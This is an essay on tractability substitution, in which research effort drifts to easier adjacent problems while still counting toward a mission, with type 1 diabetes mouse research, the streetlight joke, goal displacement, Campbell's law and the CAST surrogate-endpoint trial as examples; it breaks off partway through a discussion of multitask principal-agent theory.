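# Tractability substitution in mission research and the streetlight effect

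## Mission research, bottlenecks and the streetlight story

Tractability substitution occurs when research effort shifts from a problem that a practical goal depends on to a neighboring problem that yields results, largely regardless of whether those results help with the original problem. Researchers and funders still count the work toward the goal. This can happen wherever people pay for research because they want an outcome, such as a cure for a disease or a working fusion reactor. People who suspect it often speak of the "streetlight effect," the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the missing thing is likely to be. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. The name "streetlight effect" comes from a joke about a drunk and his keys, and the informal verb is "streetlighting."

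### Goals fixed in advance

Mission research is research that people fund or undertake to reach a stated practical goal. A charity that pays for work toward a cure for type 1 diabetes, for example, has succeeded only if patients recover. Other research succeeds or fails by the standards of its discipline, so a number theorist who proves a surprising theorem has succeeded even if no one ever finds a use for it.

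Both kinds of research can happen in one laboratory, and even in one experiment. An immunologist who works out which molecule a certain immune cell attacks has added to immunology as soon as the paper appears. But the paper's contribution to the search for a cure depends on how much it eventually helps patients, which nobody can observe at publication.

The wait for a cure can be very long. Chen, Mathews and Driver (2018), in *The Role of NOD Mice in Type 1 Diabetes Research*, noted that one strain of mouse had been the main animal model of the disease for more than 35 years, roughly the length of a scientific career. A funder deciding whether to renew a three-year grant has to rely on earlier signs, such as papers, successful animal experiments, drugs that enter a trial, and the opinion of other specialists. These are stand-ins for progress toward a cure, and any of them can improve for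 years while the cure gets little closer.

### Curing mice and curing people

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin. Injected insulin keeps patients alive but does not cure them. Any biological cure has to leave patients with working beta cells that the immune system no longer destroys. If the mission is a cure, this is a bottleneck problem, which means the mission cannot succeed until someone solves it, whatever else people solve. Cheaper insulin and better glucose monitors would help patients a great deal, but they would not solve this problem.

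The bottleneck problem is hard to work on directly. The disease can take years to develop in a person, and researchers rarely get to examine pancreatic tissue from living patients. So since the 1980s much of the work has used the NOD ("non-obese diabetic") mouse, which develops autoimmune diabetes without any intervention. Wong, Pearson and Wen (2025), in *Is the NOD mouse a good model for type 1 diabetes?*, report that the strain came from a Japanese laboratory that was breeding mice to study cataracts, where researchers noticed immune cells invading the animals' pancreatic islets, the clusters that contain the beta cells. Between 60% and 90% of the females become diabetic, starting at about 12 weeks of age. Convenience influenced the choice of model from early on. Researchers have studied a rival model, the BB rat, less, partly because it has abnormally few of certain white blood cells,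 but also because fewer laboratory reagents exist for rats and their genes are harder to modify.

Curing the NOD mouse is an adjacent problem, one close enough to the bottleneck problem in subject or vocabulary that people will credit work on it to the mission. Both problems involve the same kinds of cell, the word "diabetes" appears in both, and a researcher can describe work on either in a grant report as progress toward a cure.

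Three quantities describe how such a problem relates to the mission. Importance is how much the mission would gain if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of further effort is expected to produce. Transfer is the share of a solution's value for the adjacent problem that carries over to the bottleneck problem. The human disease is as important to the mission as a problem can be, but its tractability has been low. The mouse disease has been very tractable. *Insulitis in human type 1 diabetes* (2014), a review, cites tallies of more than 195 immune treatments that succeeded in NOD mice. Almost none of them worked in patients. A mouse cure matters to this mission only for what it contributes to a human cure, so its importance depends almost entirely on transfer.

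Not every failure in that count is a failure to transfer from mice to people. Chen and colleagues report that an effort funded by the US National Institutes of Health tried to confirm the effects of specific agents and could not repeat most of the published successes, even in mice. They also report that researchers intervene at three to four weeks of age, at ten to twelve weeks, or after the animal has become diabetic. Most of the successes came from the earliest point, long before the mouse is ill. A newly diagnosed patient resembles the third group, where very few treatments have worked. So even within the mouse work, most of the successes were on an easier version of the problem.

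Some mouse results did carry over to people. The best example is a short course of antibodies against CD3, a protein on the surface of T cells, the immune cells that do much of the damage. According to *Preclinical models for Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), lasting remissions in NOD mice laid the foundation for developing these antibodies as a therapy for people. Chen and colleagues report that when four sites tested the treatment in mice, fewer than half of the animals showed long-term reversal, and the success rate ranged from 10% at one site to 80% at another. In trials with patients who already had the disease, a minority kept some of their own insulin production, and none could stop taking insulin. In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that no success in late prevention, the middle of the three time points, had carried over to people. That changed in November 2022, when the US Food and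 Drug Administration approved one anti-CD3 antibody, teplizumab, to delay the disease in people at an early stage without symptoms, a valuable benefit but well short of a cure.

How well findings transfer from mouse to human also depends on the kind of finding. Treatments have mostly transferred poorly, but knowledge of what the immune system attacks has transferred better. Wong and colleagues describe how researchers isolated destructive T cells from NOD mice and identified two of the proteins these cells recognize, which gave others a reason to look for the same targets in people, and they found them. In another case, the target of a long-studied mouse T cell turned out to be a hybrid of a piece of insulin and a piece of another protein, and studies of such hybrids in humans followed. Wong and colleagues therefore call the mouse a "signpost" and warn against treating it as a replica.

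Transfer is awkward to use in planning because people have to estimate it before they can measure it, and the estimate can change. For years the heavy invasion of the mouse pancreas by immune cells looked like a serious mismatch, since human samples showed much less. But most of those samples came from people who had died years after diagnosis. Wong and colleagues report that more recent tissue from children diagnosed before the age of seven may show invasion at a level similar to the mouse's, so there was more reason to doubt the mouse model in 1995 than there is today.

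### The drunk, the ring and the house key

Discover magazine has told a joke that it says scientists love. Late at night, a police officer finds a drunk man crawling under a streetlight, looking for his wallet. The officer asks whether he is sure he dropped it there, and the man says he more likely dropped it across the street. When the officer asks why he is looking here, the man answers that the light is better.

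The story's origin is less certain than the confident attributions suggest. In *Joke* (2013), a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole first traced it to a 1932 issue of the scouting magazine *Boys' Life*. In that version a Mr. Snoop hunts for a five-dollar bill, and nobody is drunk. O'Toole suggested that later tellers made the searcher drunk to explain his odd behavior; a 1945 version includes the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. Two months later O'Toole had found an earlier version in the *Boston Herald* of May 1924, in which a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells an officer that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue. In a 1942 French film, the searcher has climbed up beside the lamp.

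Many people say the story is a much older tale about Nasreddin, the wise fool of Turkish, Persian and Arabic folklore, whom tradition places in the thirteenth century. O'Toole quotes a version in which Nasreddin loses a ring in his living room and looks for it in the yard, where there is more light. But that text comes from a collection published in 1989, and O'Toole gives no early date for it. In *Persian Humor in the International Context*, the folklorist Ulrich Marzolph gives reasons for caution about Nasreddin stories in general. The Persian Nasreddin is a composite, because nineteenth-century Arabic editions merged the Arab joker Juha with the Turkish Nasreddin, and a translation then brought the merged figure into Persian. Jokes of this kind constantly change characters as they spread, and Marzolph thinks the search for "original" versions is largely futile. The lost ring story may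 be medieval, but nobody cited here has shown that it is.

Nasreddin searches the dark room for a while and goes out to the yard only after failing to find the ring, whereas the drunk in the American versions never searches in the dark. A field that works on its bottleneck problem, makes no progress and drifts toward a more tractable one looks more like Nasreddin.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the theory of science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioral sciences. He first used it to criticize philosophers. Kaplan distinguished "logic-in-use," the way scientists actually reason, from "reconstructed logic," the tidied account that philosophers give of it. He argued that the crucial question about a reconstruction, however elegant, was whether it helped anyone understand the reasoning in use. He then told the story of a drunkard who looks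 for his house key under a lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, and extended the criticism to behavioral science, much of whose effort was "vitiated, in my opinion, by the principle of the drunkard's search." He gave no count of wasted studies to support this judgment. In 1980, he explained that the book had grown out of distress at the school of philosophy that had trained him, which championed science but stayed remote from its practice.

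Kaplan set the drunkard beside another of his maxims, the "law of the instrument," in which a boy given a hammer soon decides that everything he meets needs hitting. The two are easy to confuse, but the boy's hammer affects which problems he sees, while the drunkard knows what he has lost and searches where the light is. The phrase "the drunkard's search" caught on quickly, and George Farris (1968) used it in the title of an MIT working paper, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science*.

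### What the joke lacks

The story is a thin account of how research goes wrong, partly because the drunk knows, or nearly knows, where his key is. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, separates two situations that people mix up when they cite the joke. Searching under the lamp is self-deception if you know you lost your wallet in the dark alley, but it is a sensible way to start if you don't know where you lost it and are prepared to try the alley later. Researchers are usually somewhere between the two. In the 1980s nobody could have said how closely the NOD mouse would match the human disease, so trying it was a reasonable bet. Over 35 years, though, it matters more whether researchers are prepared to move on.

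Scientists can also extend the light, which is fixed in the joke. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, compares the scientist to someone who must first invent night-vision goggles and would be foolish to assemble them in the dark park, where the screws get lost. In diabetes research, for example, mice that carry human immune genes have helped researchers find further targets of the human disease, and large banks of well-preserved pancreas tissue from donors now let them examine the human organ itself.

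The story's larger omission, for mission research, is that a search in the wrong place can still produce results. The drunk finds nothing under the lamp, so he will eventually realize that his key is not there. The laboratories that worked on NOD mice had no such signal. They found one treatment after another that worked in the mice, and although many of these findings did not hold up, others were real results that could be published and built on. A search that keeps producing results is much harder to abandon than one that finds nothing, even if none of the results is what the researchers set out to find.

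The drunk also has no employer paying him for each object he finds and no colleagues watching whether he searches in a fashionable place. The only other person in the story is a policeman with no stake in the answer. A researcher has a funder who expects a report, students who need to finish a thesis, and specialists judging the work who may well have built their own careers on the same tractable problems. The drunk also admits that he lost the key somewhere else, and nobody in the story counts his search under the streetlight as progress in searching the park.

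A single searcher only has to choose where to look, but several hundred can be divided up, and it would be as odd to send them all into the dark as to keep them all under the lamp. A field's or funder's portfolio is the way its people, money and papers are distributed over lines of research. In diabetes research, that includes the split between mouse experiments, human tissue and clinical trials. Alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people, also has a portfolio. It might divide effort between examining the internal workings of AI models, testing how they behave, and devising ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Alignment is mission research because it has a practical goal set in advance, and people have to judge progress long before they can see whether it has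 succeeded. Researchers experiment on the models they have and hope that the findings will hold for more capable ones they do not have yet. Like diabetes researchers, they have to estimate how well their results will transfer before anyone can measure it.

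## A definition of tractability substitution, tested on hard cases

While transfer is still a guess, a sensible bet on an easier problem and a retreat into one can look identical. Both produce papers, and both may fail. The difference lies in why the effort moved and in what people take the work to be for. Tractability substitution has taken place when four conditions hold together:

1. Mission: people are working toward a stated practical goal that has a bottleneck problem.
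2. Shift: effort moves from the bottleneck problem to an adjacent problem.
3. Pull: effort moves because the adjacent problem yields results, and it would have moved even if everyone had known that little would transfer.
4. Credit: researchers, funders or the public still count the work as progress on the mission.

"Tractability substitution" is a description, not an established term. Exact-phrase searches found no earlier use of it for research programs, though several writers have named similar ideas.

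### Why each condition is there

Without a mission, moving to an easier problem is often good science. *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, by Herrmann, Mohseni and Orona Avakian, imagines a physicist, Alice, who wants to understand gases. She cannot predict the paths of single particles, so she studies temperature, pressure and volume instead and discovers precise laws. The paper's argument for why the freedom to switch problems helps is partly mathematical. People tend to judge a discipline by its most impressive success, which comes from the easiest task it has attempted. If the difficulty of each task is an independent draw from the same distribution, then the more tasks a discipline can try, the easier its easiest task will be on average. With difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, the easiest of five tasks has an expected difficulty of about 0.17, and the easiest of fifty about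 0.02. The paper gives only roughly even odds that this hypothesis and a companion one account for more than 1% of the variation between disciplines.

They contrast Alice with Bob, an education researcher. Policymakers want to know whether a particular intervention will raise pupils' future earnings, and Bob cannot swap that question for a nicer one. Mission researchers are in Bob's position. If Bob turned to how pupils memorize word lists, which he can test in an afternoon, while the policymakers still believed he was working on earnings, he would be taking a freedom to change questions that Alice has and he does not.

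The shift condition keeps the definition from covering every mission that is going badly. A team that spends twenty years on the bottleneck problem without making progress has had bad luck or bad ideas, but it has not substituted anything. Effort can shift even if no researcher switches problems, as when a field doubles in size and all the newcomers take up the adjacent problem.

The pull condition is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to check. Let E(T) be the share of effort that would go to the adjacent problem if people believed that a fraction T of a solution's value would transfer. People who choose the adjacent problem for the sake of the mission will reduce E as T falls, and at T = 0 they have no reason to work on it. Under tractability substitution, E barely responds to T, because the work brings the same papers and promotions whatever T is. Suppose a laboratory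 has eight of its ten people on mice and believes that half of a mouse cure's value would carry over to patients. Then a new analysis persuades everyone that the true figure is a twentieth. If the laboratory moves most of the eight to human tissue, the mission was guiding its choices. It wasn't if seven stay and the only reason anyone can give is the steady supply of results. Seven might stay for a better reason, such as that nobody can make any headway on human tissue. Substitution comes in degrees, since E can respond to T a lot, a little or not at all.

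By this standard, nobody can say for certain whether the decades of work on NOD mice were a substitution, because nobody can rerun those years with laboratories knowing from the start how well the results would transfer to humans. How laboratories responded when they learned that the results transferred poorly would be better evidence than anything in their first grant applications.

The credit condition separates substitution from a change of career. If an immunologist announces that she will now study the mouse immune system for its own sake, the diabetes mission loses a researcher, but everyone can see that she has left and somebody can replace her. If her funder still counts her work toward a cure, it looks as if she doesn't need to be replaced.

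*Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), an editorial on operations research, the use of mathematical models to guide management decisions, came close to this point. The title is Horst Rittel's term for social problems that are badly formulated and involve many people with conflicting values. Churchman wrote that operations researchers deal with such a problem by "carving off" a piece that has a feasible solution and leaving the rest to someone else, presumably a manager. He compared this to taming a beast's growl while leaving the beast as dangerous as before. An honest researcher can tell the manager how much remains unsolved, but Churchman doubted that this was enough. He thought a large computer program and months of expensive data collection would give the impression that most of the problem was under control, even if the researcher denied it. Work on a piece of the problem can therefore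 be credited as progress on the mission without anyone claiming it, so the fourth condition can hold even in a field where every researcher is honest.

Other neighboring terms apply to smaller units. *Beware tractability bias* (Young, 2021), a blog post on personal productivity, concerns one person's working day. Someone who measures the day in words written instead of hours spent writing will tend to drift toward more tractable tasks. The website Clearer Thinking uses "importance hacking" for presenting a result so that reviewers think it more worthy of publication than it is. Such a result replicates, unlike many products of statistical fishing, but it does not mean what its authors claim. Importance hacking is one way for an adjacent result to get credit for advancing the mission. However, it concerns how a finding gets published, and it could be common in a field even if no effort had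 moved to more tractable problems.

### Keys and bottle caps

In the streetlight effect, the drunk searching under the lamp still wants his keys. If a passer-by found them in the park, he would stop searching and thank her. Suppose he then starts collecting bottle caps under the lamp, gets good at it, and tells the policeman each night that the search for the keys is going well. He has now moved on to tractability substitution, and a passer-by who found the keys would not help him and might embarrass him.

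The streetlight effect and tractability substitution can each occur without the other. Suppose a team wants to know what immune cells are doing inside a patient's pancreas, but it studies blood because blood is easy to draw. If the cells that matter rarely leave the pancreas, the team is looking in the wrong place, and this is the streetlight effect. There is no substitution, though, because the team's question has not changed. It will report that it found nothing, and it will ask for pancreatic tissue as soon as someone can supply it.

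In the reverse case, suppose a program funded to find a biological cure develops glucose monitors instead. Its engineers search soundly, looking for a better sensor where they are likely to find one, and they succeed. The substitution is in the annual report, which lists the sensor as a step toward a cure.

The streetlight effect can turn into substitution without a clear break. A laboratory may study a disease in mice because it can't study it in people, and still treat every result as a clue about patients. Over the years, it may come to treat curing the mice as the result itself and mention patients only in the last paragraph of its papers. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, and people in the laboratory might disagree about when it did.

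Everyday usage doesn't distinguish the streetlight effect from tractability substitution. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* uses "streetlighting" for tackling easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. That covers both a researcher who still has the original goal but is mistaken about how to reach it and one who has adopted an easier goal. A good argument about which work would serve the original goal should persuade the first researcher, but it may have no effect on the second.

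### Answering an easier question

Psychologists have a well-tested account of a similar process in individual judgment, which Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called attribute substitution. A person who finds one property of something hard to judge instead judges a related property that comes to mind more readily, and gives that judgment as the answer to the original question.

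Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), described a 1973 experiment that tests for this strictly. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent but not creative, liked tidy systems, made corny puns and had little feel for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A separate group estimated how many students each field had. The experimenters had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less populated fields, and the correlation between resemblance and estimated enrollment was −0.65.

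A further group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told them that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, based on tests of dubious validity. With such poor evidence, the students should have relied on the size of the fields, and their likelihood ranking should have correlated negatively with the resemblance ranking. Instead the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, because the students had answered a question about resemblance. Kahneman stressed that people in this position know which question they are trying to answer but fail to notice that they are answering a different one. When they do notice, they adjust the answer or abandon it.

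Similarly, a mission funder that supports diabetes research wants to know how much closer its money has brought a cure. That is hard to judge, but the funder can easily judge how much good research the money has paid for, and the answer feels relevant. Expertise offers little protection against this substitution. Kahneman and Frederick recall a survey of 84 people at professional meetings in 1969, including some who had written statistics textbooks, who put too much trust in the results of small samples. Most of them could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation.

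A research program, though, makes its plans in committees over months. Whether that weakens the analogy depends partly on whether groups catch the error, and there is some evidence that they do. The evidence involves another fictitious character, Linda, described as a former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice. In the version Kahneman reported, 89% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller," which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, repeated the test with small incentives for a correct answer and found significantly fewer errors. When they let people consult one another, errors fell sharply, particularly as groups grew from two to three.

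A critic in *Incentives, Allies Cut Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected that the experimenters had used an easy version, in which the same person sees both options side by side. The critic argued that in real life people more often see one option at a time. Nothing then prompts them to compare the two, and a group may have nothing to correct.

This objection applies to research funders because a grant panel usually reads proposals for adjacent problems one by one and asks whether each is good. It seldom sees a proposal next to an account of what the same money would do for the bottleneck problem, perhaps because no one has written a fundable proposal on that problem. The panelists can judge every proposal correctly and never discuss the question that the funder exists to answer. The Linda experiments suggest that a side-by-side comparison would help, though their participants were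 not allocating research money.

The analogy fails in other ways. Attribute substitution is, in Kahneman's words, "a silent process," whereas research managers often choose tractable problems on purpose and write down why. *How Advanced Research Project Agencies Pick Their Programs* (Frank and Brown, 2024) examines US government agencies that fund high-risk research. People there talk openly of "Goldilocks" problems, which lie at the frontier of current knowledge and still give a clear signal of success or failure within a limited time. If such planners overlook something, it is more likely to be how well the results will transfer than the fact that they favored an easier problem.

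Attribute substitution is also easier to correct than tractability substitution once someone points it out. A student who sees the mistake about Linda can simply change the answer, while a laboratory head who sees that mouse cures rarely transfer to humans still has mouse colonies, trained staff and a grant renewal due in the spring. Attribute substitution therefore plausibly explains how reviewers come to overrate progress, but it poorly explains why a field continues the same work after its members have understood the problem. For this reason, the four conditions do not require anyone to be unaware of the shift.

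### Stepping stones, new missions and honest mistakes

A researcher who works on an easier version of a problem and says so is usually not engaged in tractability substitution. *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, a post about alignment research, recommends dropping some constraints to newcomers who freeze because they are trying to satisfy every requirement at once. The easier version is then a stepping stone, and how good it is depends on whether the work transfers to the original problem. The pull condition is not met as long as the researcher would leave the easier version on learning that it led nowhere.

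Calling a simplification a stepping stone is not enough, however, because the label is easy to apply and can remain after researchers stop intending to move on. Cherrier, in *The Price of Virtue*, traced this in economics, where theorists make unrealistic assumptions to keep a model solvable and expect to lift them once the mathematics or the computers improve. Often the assumptions stay and become conventions of the whole field, which Cherrier calls "tractability traps." One of them, the "representative agent," lets a single imaginary decision maker stand in for a whole population. It made an important class of macroeconomic models solvable, but it also made them unusable for studying how economic shocks change the distribution of income and wealth. Cherrier quotes Paul Krugman's admission that economists have made some silly assumptions so often that they come to seem natural. She is writing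 about parts of models, and much of economics has no mission in the sense used here, so these traps are not all substitutions. But they show how a temporary simplification can become permanent without anyone deciding to keep it. A declared stepping stone therefore deserves review every few years, and the declaration is more useful if it names the dropped constraint and says when someone will restore it.

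A program that openly changes its mission fails the credit condition. Suppose the trustees of a charity for curing type 1 diabetes conclude after twenty years that a cure is out of reach. They rewrite the charter and tell donors that the money will now go to better glucose monitors. They chose the new problem because it was easier, and would have chosen it even if none of the work helped to find a cure. But donors who want a cure can now give to someone else, so there is no substitution. The case is less clear if the charity keeps its old name and posters. Churchman's doubt about caveats applies here too, since a notice in the annual report may never reach the person putting coins in a collecting tin. To the extent that donors still think they are paying for a cure, there is substitution despite the trustees' candor.

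A team can also be wrong about the bottleneck for reasons unrelated to ease. Researchers might believe that stopping the immune attack is the whole task because they expect the surviving beta cells to recover afterward. If they spend ten hard years on human trials and stop the attack, but the patients still need insulin, they have made an ordinary scientific mistake while doing difficult work, and the pull condition fails. From outside, it may be impossible to tell this team from one that came to believe its problem was the bottleneck because it was tractable, since both may be sincere. How they respond when the belief is refuted is more telling. A team that was merely mistaken moves to replacing beta cells, while a team drawn in by ease is likely to find another reason why its old work was central.

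### The lucky cure

Suppose a laboratory keeps curing mice because the work produces papers, and it has long since stopped asking about patients. Its latest treatment then turns out to cure people as well. The laboratory still meets the four conditions for tractability substitution, because they concern why effort moved and how people accounted for it, and the later success changes neither.

The definition leaves out the outcome because a funder has to decide before the outcome is known. Patients have no reason to care why a laboratory chose its problem, and some substituted work will turn out to be valuable. The anti-CD3 antibodies, which went from NOD mice to an approved drug, could have come from laboratories that watched transfer closely or from laboratories that ignored it. A funder can infer little about the next grant from one lucky cure. A string of cures would be much stronger evidence,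 because it would mean that transfer was higher than people had supposed, and more work on mice might then be justified whatever had drawn the laboratories there.

### When nobody is left on the bottleneck

In the last case, every researcher in a field chooses sensibly, but no one is working on the bottleneck problem. This can happen in at least three ways, and the four conditions do not give the same result for all of them.

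Suppose a hundred researchers all care about the mission, and each assumes that ten or twenty of the others are handling the bottleneck problem. Each then picks the adjacent problem where one more person would help most. Their reasoning is sound given what they believe, but it leaves a gap that nobody intended. Yet the pull condition fails, because they are choosing with transfer in mind. This is a failure of coordination, and a list of who is working on what may be enough to fix it, because some will move once they see it.

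Now suppose researchers know about the gap but avoid the bottleneck because they have to earn a living. Gross (2024) argues that something like this is built into science, because scientists largely govern themselves and set their own rewards. Huge prizes for major discoveries would draw more people into risky projects, but would put scientists' livelihoods at so much risk that they would be worse off. The incentives researchers will accept are therefore too weak to produce the risk-taking that would speed science most. Risky problems and bottlenecks are different, but a bottleneck that has resisted everyone so far is usually a risky place to start a career. In such a field, learning that transfer is low would change very little, because researchers would still have the same reasons to avoid the bottleneck. If funders keep crediting the work to the mission, this is tractability substitution,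 even though no single researcher has done anything unreasonable.

In the third route, nobody changes their mind. Some researchers start on the bottleneck problem, others start on the adjacent one, and all of them stick to their choice. Those on the bottleneck publish little, lose their funding and leave, while those on the adjacent problem get grants and train students. After twenty years, nearly everyone works on the adjacent problem. Each of them may sincerely believe that the work transfers well, and might even leave it if they learned otherwise. But if funders renew grants by results alone, evidence about transfer doesn't affect who stays, and the field ends up concentrated on the adjacent problem whether or not the work transfers well. The portfolio can then meet all four conditions even though nobody in it meets the pull condition.

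This is a reason to apply the concept to portfolios first. We can ask whether the effort would have moved even if transfer were known to be small. That question is about how a distribution responds to information, so it has an answer even where no one chose the distribution. A program is a portfolio with a manager, so we can also ask what the manager knew and whether the manager could have kept some people on the bottleneck. The concept is much less useful for a single researcher. One immunologist working on mice may be exactly what the mission needs if enough others are working on human tissue, and a complete record of her motives would not show whether enough others are doing so.

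## How it differs from goal displacement, Campbell's law and surrogate measures

A portfolio can drift from its mission even if nobody moves to an easier problem. Staff may come to care more about procedures than about their purpose. Managers may reward a number until it no longer measures what it once did, and doctors may treat a warning sign while the underlying danger grows. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and physicians described these failures decades ago, so it is fair to ask whether tractability substitution is just one of them under a new name.

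### Rules that become the purpose

In a 1940 essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain how capable officials become unhelpful. He argued that an office handling thousands of cases works only if its officials do the same thing in the same circumstances, which requires discipline. That discipline depends on feeling, because officials have to be devoted to their duties and keenly aware of the limits of their authority. Merton thought organizations cultivate more of this feeling than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer adds a margin of safety to the supports of a bridge.

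This surplus also leads officials to become devoted to the rules themselves instead of the organization's aims. Merton called this process displacement of goals, and quoted the phrase "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value" to describe it. Career incentives strengthen it, because officials who can expect promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension have good reason to avoid anything irregular. Merton thought that they largely adapt their thoughts and feelings to the career they expect. The habits that make the office efficient in ordinary cases then make it inefficient in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, and people inside the office seldom fully realize this.

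Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled on an American-flagged ship with an American expedition to Little America. The officials had no target to meet and did not misreport anything.

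Merton thought self-interest explained only part of this rigidity. He wrote that officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes to established routines, especially changes that others impose. This may be the part of his account that fits research best. A laboratory that has spent twenty years learning to breed and treat one strain of mouse may keep using it out of pride in that skill, as well as to protect its grant.

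Still, rule-bound officials handle the same cases as before rather than moving to an easier problem, and following every rule may be harder than using judgment. Researchers who drift to an adjacent problem, by contrast, can be inventive and impatient with procedure. The two ideas overlap when work on the adjacent problem began as a means of solving the original one. A laboratory that began studying mice to help patients, and now treats curing mice as the goal, has turned a means into an end, which is Merton's process in its general form, without the rules. But a program that gives up on a biological cure and builds glucose monitors has not done this, because the monitors were never a step toward the cure. A whole field can also shift through career selection, even if nobody in it comes to value anything new.

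Merton had come closer to describing tractability substitution two years earlier, in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), where he listed the ways people respond when their society prizes a goal but they lack effective, accepted means of reaching it. One response, which he called ritualism, is to give up the goal as out of reach but keep to the approved conduct. In a footnote he added that a "mythology" may grow up around the ritual, so that the conduct still looks like a means to the goal. This resembles the credit condition, under which work that no longer aims at a cure still appears in the annual report as a step toward one. Merton was writing about conformity to social norms, though, and his ritualists keep doing what they did before, whereas researchers who substitute have taken up different work.

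### Numbers that people reward

Campbell's law concerns indicators, the numbers people use to track something they cannot easily observe. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." He called these "pessimistic laws," in the plural, because both the number and the activity it measures can be corrupted.

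Both happened with clearance rates, the share of crimes that a police department solves. When officials and the public pressured departments with low rates, some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the rates inaccurate. Campbell also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false. The pressure had then changed who got punished and how severely. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

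The economist Charles Goodhart made the related point that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes," the original version of his law as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity may have been real but depended on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

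### A heart trial in which the measure worked

A similar collapse can occur when everyone measures accurately and nobody is trying to look good. A clinical trial's endpoints are the outcomes it measures. The outcome that matters to patients may take years to appear, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, which appears sooner and usually goes with that outcome. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

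In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced premature beats, and they had drugs that suppressed these beats. Nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers the first two years. The investigators recruited patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They counted the beats with a portable recorder and tried up to three drugs on each patient. In 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the beats. Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, so every patient in it had already improved on the surrogate measure.

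Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final analysis, as summarized by the medical digest Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, the danger the drugs were supposed to reduce, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

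The recordings were accurate. Premature beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also raised the death rate, through a mechanism the investigators could not identify. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a journal article on the interim results, notes that the drugs' makers already had data on more than 3,000 patients with no indication of this harm. People with damaged hearts often die anyway, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell a death that a drug caused from one it failed to prevent.

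The trial tested transfer, and the people who ran it were not engaged in tractability substitution. According to a copy of the registry entry, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, their main outcome was sudden cardiac death, and their second was death from any cause. They abandoned two drugs after seeing the data on deaths. They kept testing a third, moricizine, but stopped that too in August 1991 because of excess deaths. They changed course in response to evidence about transfer, so the pull condition fails.

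The years before the trial are harder to judge. Philosophers of medicine usually cite the case to show that doctors should trust trial statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a different reading by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees massive sponsorship bias in the case, rooted in the drug makers' financial interests. If Holman is right, some of the work on suppressing premature beats might have continued regardless of what people knew about survival. That would mean some tractability substitution occurred alongside the failed surrogate.

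After the trial showed that the surrogate had failed in one group of patients, doctors also had to decide how far that result applied to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they applied it too broadly, avoiding flecainide in kinds of heart disease that the trial had never studied.

### Is it only Campbell's law?

The skeptic could accept that rigid offices and failed surrogates are different and still insist that tractability substitution is Campbell's law with publications as the indicator. The argument goes like this:

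1. Funders can count papers, but they cannot observe progress on the bottleneck problem.
2. They therefore renew grants and reward people according to the papers.
3. Researchers have limited time, so an hour spent on one problem is an hour lost to the other.
4. An hour on the adjacent problem produces more papers.
5. So researchers move to the adjacent problem, and the indicator has distorted the research that funders use it to monitor.

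Economic theory supports this argument. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the mathematics for a homeowner who hires a contractor.

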